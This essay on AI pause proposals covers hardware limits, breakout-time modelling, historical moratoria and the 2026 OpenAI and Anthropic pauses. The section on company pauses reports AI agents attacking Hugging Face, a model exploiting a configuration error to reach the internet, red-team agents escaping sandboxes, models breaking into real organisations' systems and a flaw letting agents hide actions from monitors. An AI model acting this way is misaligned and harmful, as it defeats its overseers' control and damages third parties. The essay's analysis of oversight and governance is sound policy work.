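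They would also allow some training in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. This would let useful science continue, but it could also produce the more efficient methods that shorten the pause, unless the preserves restricted what researchers published.

Inference-only chips also would not freeze what AI can do, because extra compute at the time of use and better software could still improve an approved model's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, and that their patterns of chip use may become harder to tell apart. If a chip physically cannot train, the second concern matters less, but the first remains. Holliday is right that inference-only chips would prevent AI systems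 from improving themselves by training successors, but millions of copies of Astra could still look for better algorithms on paper and wait for somebody to test them.

The designers admit two other drawbacks. The first is that their plan relies on both the United States and China wanting to pause. If either openly refused, other countries could only slow that country's progress. The second is that if nobody may train rival models, the companies that own the approved ones could become monopolists. The designers say regulators would have to stop these companies from exploiting their position, which probably means controlling prices as well as chips.

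### Plan A and the shrinking time to respond

In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI under the agreement until 2035, pause at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power and opens its research to the other. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and any training must happen in audited clusters.

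Inspectors will not discover every breach immediately, so the pause also depends on how long a secret project would need to succeed. Diplomats call the equivalent period for a nuclear bomb "breakout time". If a cheat needs a year to catch up with the leader and inspectors discover the project after five months, the leader has seven months to respond, for example by resuming development. If the cheat needs less than six months, the leader has a few weeks at most.

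Gan calculates how this period changes during a pause. The calculation uses a scale of AI capability, F, on which 0 is a model that can automate machine learning engineering and 1 is a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leading country has stopped at F = 0. The follower is six months behind, at F_B = −0.0585. If it starts cheating, it advances each month by

a × e^(γt) × 10^(F_B) + δ × (F − F_B).

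The first term represents the follower's own research, where t is the number of months since the pause began, a is 0.0016, and γ is set so that research capacity doubles every year. The second term represents copying, which closes a fraction δ, about 10.6%, of the remaining gap each month.

If the follower cheats on the first day, it closes the gap in 12 months. Its own research adds 0.0014 a month, and copying at first adds 0.0062. At that combined speed it would take under eight months, but copying slows as the gap closes.

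If both countries honour the pause for two years before the follower cheats, the gap is still 0.0585, and copying would still add 0.0062 in the first month. But the follower's computing power doubles every six months, so by then it is 16 times as great. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research is four times as fast and adds 0.0056 a month. The follower now catches up in 5.74 months.

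The table extends the example with the same equation. Gan gives the figures for the start and for month 24.

| Month in which the follower cheats | First month's gain from own research | First month's gain from copying | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 12 months |
| 12 | 0.0028 | 0.0062 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 0.0056 | 0.0062 | 5.7 months |
| 36 | 0.0113 | 0.0062 | 3.5 months |
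| 60 | 0.0452 | 0.0062 | 1.1 months |

At the end of a five-year pause like Plan A's, the leader would have about five weeks to discover the breach, decide what to do and restart its own programme, and governments often act more slowly than that.

In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even on the first day.

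Gan's assumption about the lead looks reasonable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American companies. This also supports Gan's view that copying matters a great deal. But a more evenly matched follower would catch up sooner. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

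*AI breakout time* argues that pausing at a higher capability level leaves less time to respond, because stronger models help researchers build their successors faster. Gan's example pauses at the bottom of the scale, while Plan A pauses near the top, where Gan assumes that AI makes research ten times as productive. If everything else stayed the same, including the gap between leader and follower, then on the first day of the pause the follower would be about three months from catching up. Gan's figures may therefore overstate how much time Plan A would leave to respond.

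In other respects the test may be too harsh. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and different values would change the dates. The example also assumes that a cheat needs only to catch up with the leader to gain an advantage worth the risk. On the other hand, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not what a country loses when foreign inspectors learn its secrets.

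Gan suggests several ways to extend the pause. If both countries did matching amounts of safety research and could verify it, cooperation would be worth more to each of them, and the agreement would hold until month 25.5. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response would also help. None of the extensions Gan calculates reaches month 60, so Plan A would need several at once.

It could instead slow the growth in computing power, as the hardwired pause would. If the follower's research capacity stayed at its starting level, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, both on the first day and after five years. Slowing that growth would probably do more for Plan A than any improvement in inspections. The follower could still shorten the catch-up time by secretly finding better algorithms. Gan's model ties the speed of the follower's research to computing power and leaves out any methods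 the follower might accumulate during the pause.

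## What do earlier moratoria in science and arms control show?

Nobody has yet tried to enforce an AI pause across several countries, so people on both sides argue from older cases. For example, the 2023 letter cited human cloning. Biologists, funding agencies and nuclear powers have halted work they thought dangerous, and four of these halts had very different results.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

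Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford gave up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other laboratories carried on. By 1974 scientists were requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, for the experiment Berg had abandoned, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

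Berg therefore tried to get everyone to stop together. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal Science, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The halt was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

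The letter had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories. Berg (2004) nevertheless wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same. Berg is not a neutral witness, but the claim is plausible because academic scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, so they had little to gain from doing one in secret.

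After seven months, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched precautions to the estimated risk, from lab coats for the least risky experiments to airlocks and showers for the riskiest. The scientists continued to put off a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced these recommendations with official guidelines.

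The moratorium could end quickly partly because biologists found they could breed safer bacteria without doing the forbidden experiments. For one class of work, the NIH required strains so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Supporters of AI regulation cite this case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the decades without a documented public health incident show that risky research can proceed under careful controls. But Berg wrote that by 2004 the overwhelming view was that the experiments had posed no risk. If that view is right, there would have been no incidents even without precautions. The case is therefore weak evidence that the scientists' safeguards would have contained a real danger, though it is good evidence that scientists can stop briefly with little loss.

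The halt also came just before serious money entered the field. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after both named inventors had signed the letter, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, a researcher in San Francisco who was racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the results after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them. Genentech lawfully avoided the guidelines, which had been written for natural genes, by building an artificial insulin gene. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well on later controversies, which economic self-interest and ethical conflict often complicate.

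### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or other organism to give it new or stronger abilities. In 2012 two groups reported that they had made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading through the air. The pause bound only researchers who wanted federal money, and officials encouraged everyone else to join. That November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped the affected work it funded by contract, but that researchers who already held grants were pausing voluntarily. The NIH had at first identified 18 projects that might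 be affected.

Compliance was easy to check for new projects because scientists have to describe their experiments to get a grant. Officials could allow exceptions for urgent public health or security needs. NIH director Francis Collins later said the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments during the moratorium, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

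The pause on gain-of-function research was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials expected this to take less than a year, but it took 38 months. The government's advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment and finished their recommendations in June 2016, and the final policy came 18 months later. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes the policy's eight criteria, one of which requires that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that researchers could always meet this criterion by asking whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, since only the dangerous experiment can answer that with certainty. Tom Inglesby, a health security expert, would have liked to see the new reviews working before the pause ended.

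Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government replaced its rules again and prohibited federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The 2014 pause gave officials time to write a policy, which was all that was needed to end it, but experts still disagreed about whether the research was worth the risk.

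### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any descendants inherit the change. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left human genetic engineering off the agenda. About forty years later, the gene-editing tool CRISPR made the question urgent, and *Trust in Science* notes that scientists handled it in much the same way, with a published appeal followed by a large conference.

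The organisers of that conference, held in Washington in December 2015, declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society. Laboratory research could continue. The declaration was not legally binding, although many countries had laws or rules of their own. Eleven years later, hardly anyone would claim that its conditions have been met. They closely resemble the conditions for lifting the ban proposed in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

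In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist had just found his trial in a Chinese registry. Several foreign scientists had known about his plan, and some had advised him against it, but none had spoken out publicly. So the shared norm against such editing was strong enough for experts to disapprove in private, but they had no clear duty to report him and no obvious place to do it.

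The restraint survived He Jiankui's violation, and no wave of imitators followed. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the violation later led China to make implanting edited embryos a crime. Stricter rules would be little comfort, though, if the first violation had been a catastrophe.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

The nuclear test moratorium involved hostile states, so it is the closest of the four to a pause between the United States and China. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to begin talks on a test ban on 31 October 1958 and to stop testing while they talked. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, and then all three stopped without having signed a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but promised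 to give notice first.

Each side monitored the other for nuclear tests from outside its borders. Explosions in the atmosphere leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, but seismologists could not reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. So the negotiators argued for years about how many inspections they would need on each other's territory. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more before the moratorium ended.

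The moratorium on nuclear testing held for 34 months. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It tested dozens more that autumn, including the largest in history. A programme of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while the diplomats were still talking. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks, but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Designers of an AI pause fear similar secret preparation.

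In 1963 the three states signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without inspectors. Tests moved underground, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons. A cap on training compute could similarly lead developers to put more effort into improving algorithms.

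### How does AI compare?

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Heritable editing | Nuclear tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work? | A small but growing group of laboratories | A few specialised laboratories | Many fertility and genetics laboratories | Three states, later France | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Commercial value at the time | Small, but rising fast | Small | Small | None, but great military value | Enormous, with military value too |
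| Could others see a violation? | Mostly through publication | Yes, if federally funded | Poorly, before a birth | Yes, except small underground tests | Probably for huge training runs; poorly for algorithms |
| Shared norms | Strong among leading scientists | Divided | Strong | Weak between the rivals | Divided |
| Did safety depend on the halted work? | Hardly | Disputed | Partly | For some warheads | Disputed |

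The biggest difference between these moratoria and a pause on AI is money. None of them stopped an industry from improving a product it was already selling to millions of people. Homeland Security News Wire writes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research, so it could enforce its rules by withholding money. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so a government would need a law to have similar power over them.

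A pause in frontier AI development seems easier to monitor than one in gene editing. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a fertility clinic to create gene-edited babies, and these are far easier to hide than a frontier data centre. There are also few enough AI developers for a negotiation. In both respects, frontier AI currently resembles nuclear testing more than biology.

The last row of the table matters for anyone who wants a pause to give safety researchers time. Biologists could make safer bacteria during their moratorium, whereas Amodei thinks that alignment research needs capable models to study. The nuclear moratorium also hindered safety work. American weapons designers worried that an accident, such as a plane crash, might set off a nuclear explosion in some warheads. The normal way to find out was a nuclear test, so Eisenhower approved secret experiments with yields so small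 that officials did not count them as tests. An AI pause would probably face similar pressure to exempt training runs that developers described as safety research, and inspectors would need a rule for deciding which ones qualified.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily agree to prohibit research they are not sure they can contain. That is fair for a short halt, but according to Berg, the participants had a stake in resuming the research and expected to do so soon. The draft treaty would ask AI researchers to give up much of their field for as long as the danger lasted, and Asilomar is little evidence of whether they would agree.

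Opponents can fairly cite He and the Soviet Union as evidence that someone will eventually break a promise that nobody enforces, but this does not show that such promises are useless. Three rival nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty and with poor means of detecting underground tests. Two years after the moratorium collapsed, they signed a treaty that lasted. The fear that a temporary halt will drag on also has some support, since both halts on virus research ended far later than planned.

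### Moratoria that nobody adopted

Famous moratoria are a biased sample, because people tend to forget the ones that were proposed and never happened. The four cases offer some evidence of how a pause might fare once it starts, but not of how likely a proposed pause is to start. Estimating that would require counting the proposals that failed, which are hard to find.

In 1939 Leo Szilard and other physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, for fear that Germany would use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort did not succeed until about a year later. In 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing, under which governments would promise not to allow it for a fixed period. Governments did not adopt the proposal, and it is far less well known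 than the earlier moratorium that made Berg famous.

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, says Boudreaux and colleagues apply to AI the lesson that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An AI pause that froze China several months behind the United States would have this problem.

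## What happened when AI companies paused their own work?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work while competitors carried on, unlike earlier moratoria, which stopped several rivals at once. The pauses were short and outsiders could check very little about them, but they are the best direct evidence of what a frontier developer does when it pauses work.

### Conditional promises

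Some AI companies promise in their safety policies to hold a model back if it becomes dangerous before they can control it. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which is "Critical". OpenAI has also said that its responses to unacceptable risks will include "slowing or stopping" work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard. The company itself decides which risks are unacceptable.

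Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, whatever its rivals did. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In 2023, Belrose had made much the same argument against a one-sided pause.

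But Anthropic may never have a lead that counts as significant. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a few months is too little, the new policy lets Anthropic carry on in almost any situation, and even if it is enough, Anthropic judges for itself when it has such a lead.

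In June Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." In October Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing. Based on that document, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

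Both OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily paused some of their own work by about six months after the AI publication Transformer reported on the February change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses".

### OpenAI's two halts

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents, which had attacked Hugging Face, had also compromised its own research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company shut down a service it used for training that day, and also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one by one and let each resume when it seemed safe.

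On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*. The company said it had slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

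Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. OpenAI isolated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. Staff are now expected to stop the work if the monitoring system raises an alarm about a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

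OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The two-week halt took up about 4% of a year, while the company must pay for monitoring as long as it runs these models. So the safeguards may well cost more than the pause.

In September an internal OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake for 20 September.

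OpenAI spent part of those 11 days having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred frontier training from the internet, and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models. This is good evidence that even a short pause can achieve something if a company knows what it wants to fix.

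The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI's systems were safe when work resumed. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take some effort. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, separately reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

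### Anthropic's suspension, delay and waiting period

Anthropic's first pause also followed an accident. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports from the prospectus that an error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner left the testing environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. Suspending the evaluations removed one danger but also stopped some of the tests that measure how dangerous a model is. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said the pause in training had lasted several weeks.

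The prospectus, filed on 26 October, also first disclosed a longer delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its models and intellectual property from theft. On 30 November Amodei announced what appears to be the same delay, describing it as "at least six weeks" and giving alignment as a second reason. He said no incident had prompted it.

Mathur lists what the company was doing with the time in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and was replacing outside software with its own, improving its training data, and checking new algorithms for safety before adopting them. Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That number means little without knowing how serious the issues were, and Amodei said that AI tools were finding flaws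 on this scale across the industry.

Anthropic also held back models it had already trained. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of some newer models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. More unusually, Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model to test and monitor it further, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Unlike a hold on public release, that delay can also slow work on the next model.

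During the 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also will not use the model internally for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

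As a brake, 14 days is very weak, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, the wait costs

14 × (1 − 1/s) days.

If a new model sped up research by 10%, the two-week wait would set Anthropic's research back by just over one day. Even if every new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would set it back by only a week. The wait would do more good if evaluators used it to find a reason not to proceed, but it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has tested the model.

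| | OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November to January | Anthropic, waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra might be Critical | A model gained internet access | Models broke into real systems during tests | None, according to Amodei | Fear of recursive self-improvement |
| Work stopped | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Some cybersecurity evaluations; riskier training environments | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable |
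| Work that continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Security testing and repairs | Other training | Smaller-scale research; sale of existing models | Safety and security work; all work with older models |
| Length | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | Several weeks | At least six weeks | 14 days for each model |
| Who could check? | OpenAI named no outside checker | METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's systems but had not verified the repairs | Testing partners could notice missing evaluations, but could not see training | Anthropic named no outside checker | Anthropic named no outside checker |
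| What changed before work resumed? | Stricter isolation and wider monitoring | Repairs; no internet access for frontier training | Anthropic investigated and notified those affected | Not yet resumed in early December; staff and computing clusters reorganised | No change required |

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, Business Standard reports. The dates make this plausible. On 19 September, a week after Anthropic's Amodei called for slower development, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company was considering launching a model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause.

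In theory, Anthropic's six-week delay is a real sacrifice too. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. A three-month lead over another American company would shrink by nearly half. AI is also improving faster than it used to. After a review inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that speed, six weeks of progress equals about 12 weeks at the old one, with a range of eight to 18.

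The actual setback is smaller, because Anthropic kept doing research that it can use when pretraining starts. Amodei concedes in the notes to his essay that this research will make up for part of the delay. The company also kept selling its existing models and released two more, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Anthropic may have given up more in a less publicized delay earlier in the year. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders cannot check his estimate either, but customers could see that the model was unavailable.

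Amodei hopes that such sacrifices will spread. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company adopts a responsible practice, and others copy it to attract the best staff. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He admits that the method works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment tactic but thinks the overall strategy is bad on balance, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards a standard of safety that he finds inadequate.

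Within days of the September essay, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But it did not match the pretraining delay when it published its own proposals on 30 November. Companies have much less reason to copy a delay, because it gives rivals time to catch up, whereas embedded evaluators are only an inconvenience.

### Was the delay good for business?

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei published his essay 11 days later, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day. Homeland Security News Wire noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance before their listings, which should make restraint harder. Tech Trenches suspects that restraint was part of the sales pitch.

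The blog's case rests partly on timing. Amodei's September essay came ten days before Opus 5.5, the prospectus came out on 26 October, and the latest Fable and Mythos models appeared ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this, and the pattern is weaker than it looks. Of the 80 days between 12 September and 30 November, 69 fell within 11 days of one of these four Anthropic launches and financial milestones, so a date picked at random would probably have looked suspicious too.

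The share price isn't conclusive evidence. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the stock. Investors had also learned of a delay five weeks earlier from the prospectus, where Anthropic listed it among the risks and warned that pauses could reduce revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

That disclosure is the best public evidence that the delay is real, since false statements in a prospectus can bring lawsuits. But it is poor evidence that the delay was expensive, because companies going public usually disclose every risk they can think of, as finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic planned to use AI to build better AI, and expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also thought that, in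 the prospectus, the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic described its caution more modestly to investors than to everyone else.

The reason given in the prospectus was to keep thieves away from a model. That protects the public, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have postponed a training run until its security was good enough. It would have had less reason to move more than 100 people to safety work or to stop using its best new model for two weeks.

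A more serious charge is that Anthropic wants regulation that would hamper its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules for its own benefit. Tech Trenches argues that a company with $81 billion of new money can easily afford evaluators and waiting periods, while a smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier would struggle. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas AI rules are being debated openly and the public is wary of the industry.

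Some of the lobbying happened in private. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, though Anthropic soon promised to revise that part. Six weeks later, Amodei called for much stronger federal powers and for states to remain free to go further.

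Anthropic's draft law is awkward for the company, but it doesn't fit the usual charge of regulatory capture very well. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to draft a law that let regulators intervene so rarely. The draft looks more like an ordinary attempt to avoid interference. It is a better reason than the timing to doubt how hard Anthropic will push for the rules in Amodei's essay.

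### From volunteers to a rule for everyone

If OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to stop alone for a few weeks, they should find it easier to stop under a rule that also binds their rivals. Their experience also counters the worry that a frontier developer is too complicated to halt. OpenAI stopped its most capable models and restarted them 11 days later, and Anthropic postponed a training run and found other work for the people assigned to it.

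But the engineers who sorted dangerous jobs from harmless ones knew those jobs well. A regulator without similar knowledge would have to stop everything. Both companies also chose what to stop and could resume whenever they were satisfied. Nobody has seen how either would behave if an outside authority refused to let it restart, or how a company that never wanted to pause would respond to an order to do so. None of these halts lasted long enough to build up much compute overhang.

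Most of these pauses also came after something had gone wrong. After an accident, a company has a definite fault to repair and a fairly clear idea of when it has finished. Campaigners want developers to stop before an accident, when neither the fault nor the end point is obvious. The nearest precedent for such a pause is Anthropic's pretraining delay, which had not ended by early December.

Checking would also have to be much better. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought it was still paused. In a joint pause, its rivals might have sat idle in the meantime. A company could avoid this by letting its evaluators report the restart. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, although the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Amodei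 says embedded evaluators have since begun work there. Such evaluators could confirm the day pretraining starts without revealing anything about how the model works.

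## What did Chollet mean by a moratorium on overreaction?

In response to the 2023 open letter, François Chollet suggested that people spend six months not overreacting to large language models, while research continued. Anyone could join this moratorium, whereas only a handful of companies can pause frontier training. Searches have not turned up his original post, so its exact words and date are uncertain. It is also unclear whether he said outright that people overreact in both directions, though his later statements suggest he thinks they do.

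Chollet's suggestion reads as a joke with a serious point. It copies the letter's six-month period, but it is not strictly a moratorium, because no authority could order people to stay calm and it would depend on each person's own judgment. The serious point is that people believe too much about AI on too little evidence, which Chollet had already said before the letter appeared.

### What Chollet thinks of language models

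Chollet created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and worked on it at Google for nine years before leaving to start an AI company, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. He also designed the ARC benchmarks, sets of coloured-grid puzzles that test whether a system can handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

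In January 2023, two months before the open letter, Chollet wrote a Twitter thread in which he compared the AI boom to the excitement in 2021 over web3, a plan to rebuild internet services on blockchains. He wrote that everyone seemed certain AI would change civilisation and return investors' money a hundredfold within two or three years. Harrison Dupré reports on the thread in *Deep Learning Expert Says GPT Startups May Be in for a Very Rude Awakening*.

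Even in Chollet's optimistic case, AGI would remain a pipe dream, though generative AI might become a common way to use most technology products. In the pessimistic case, language models would sell only to niches such as marketing and copywriting, and the boom would turn out to be a complete bubble. He expected something in between. The pessimistic forecast proved far too low, but his complaint about how people formed their beliefs doesn't depend on it. He wrote that hype attracted investment, which produced more hype, and that unsupported claims became common wisdom because enough people repeated them.

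In a later post, which the blog ruk.ca reproduces, Chollet rejected "two rather thoughtless extremes". One is that language models are AGI and reason as people do, and the other is that they are "dumb and useless". He described a language model as a curve fitted to a very large set of data. It memorises examples and fills in the gaps between them, so it can be very useful for a known task that resembles its training data, but it struggles with anything new. The blog compares this to travelling with a few memorised phrases, which are enough to order coffee in Spain but don't help when the bus stops in the middle of nowhere and everyone has to get off.

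Chollet wrote this in February 2024, almost a year after the letter, so it is only indirect evidence of what he meant in 2023. Still, it fits well with the idea of overreaction in both directions.

He also opposed the kind of limit the letter's supporters wanted. In November 2023 he wrote that two things in AI might need regulation: reckless deployment of some harmful applications, and monopolistic behaviour by some providers of language models. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects Chollet's posts, quotes him calling caps on a model's size or compute "pointless" and comparing them to caps on the size of a database. Chollet's moratorium was therefore an alternative to a pause in training, not an addition to it. But a model trained with more compute can often do things that a smaller one can't, whereas a larger database only stores more records, so the comparison persuades only people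 who already share his view of language models.

### An argument for restraint

Chollet's statements suggest an argument for his moratorium. The following version is a reconstruction, and he might not accept every step.

1. People act on what they believe AI can do.
2. Those beliefs often go further than the evidence.
3. The resulting decisions do harm that a pause in research would not prevent.
4. People would make better decisions if they held back.
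5. So restraint in how people react to AI could matter as much as restraint in research.

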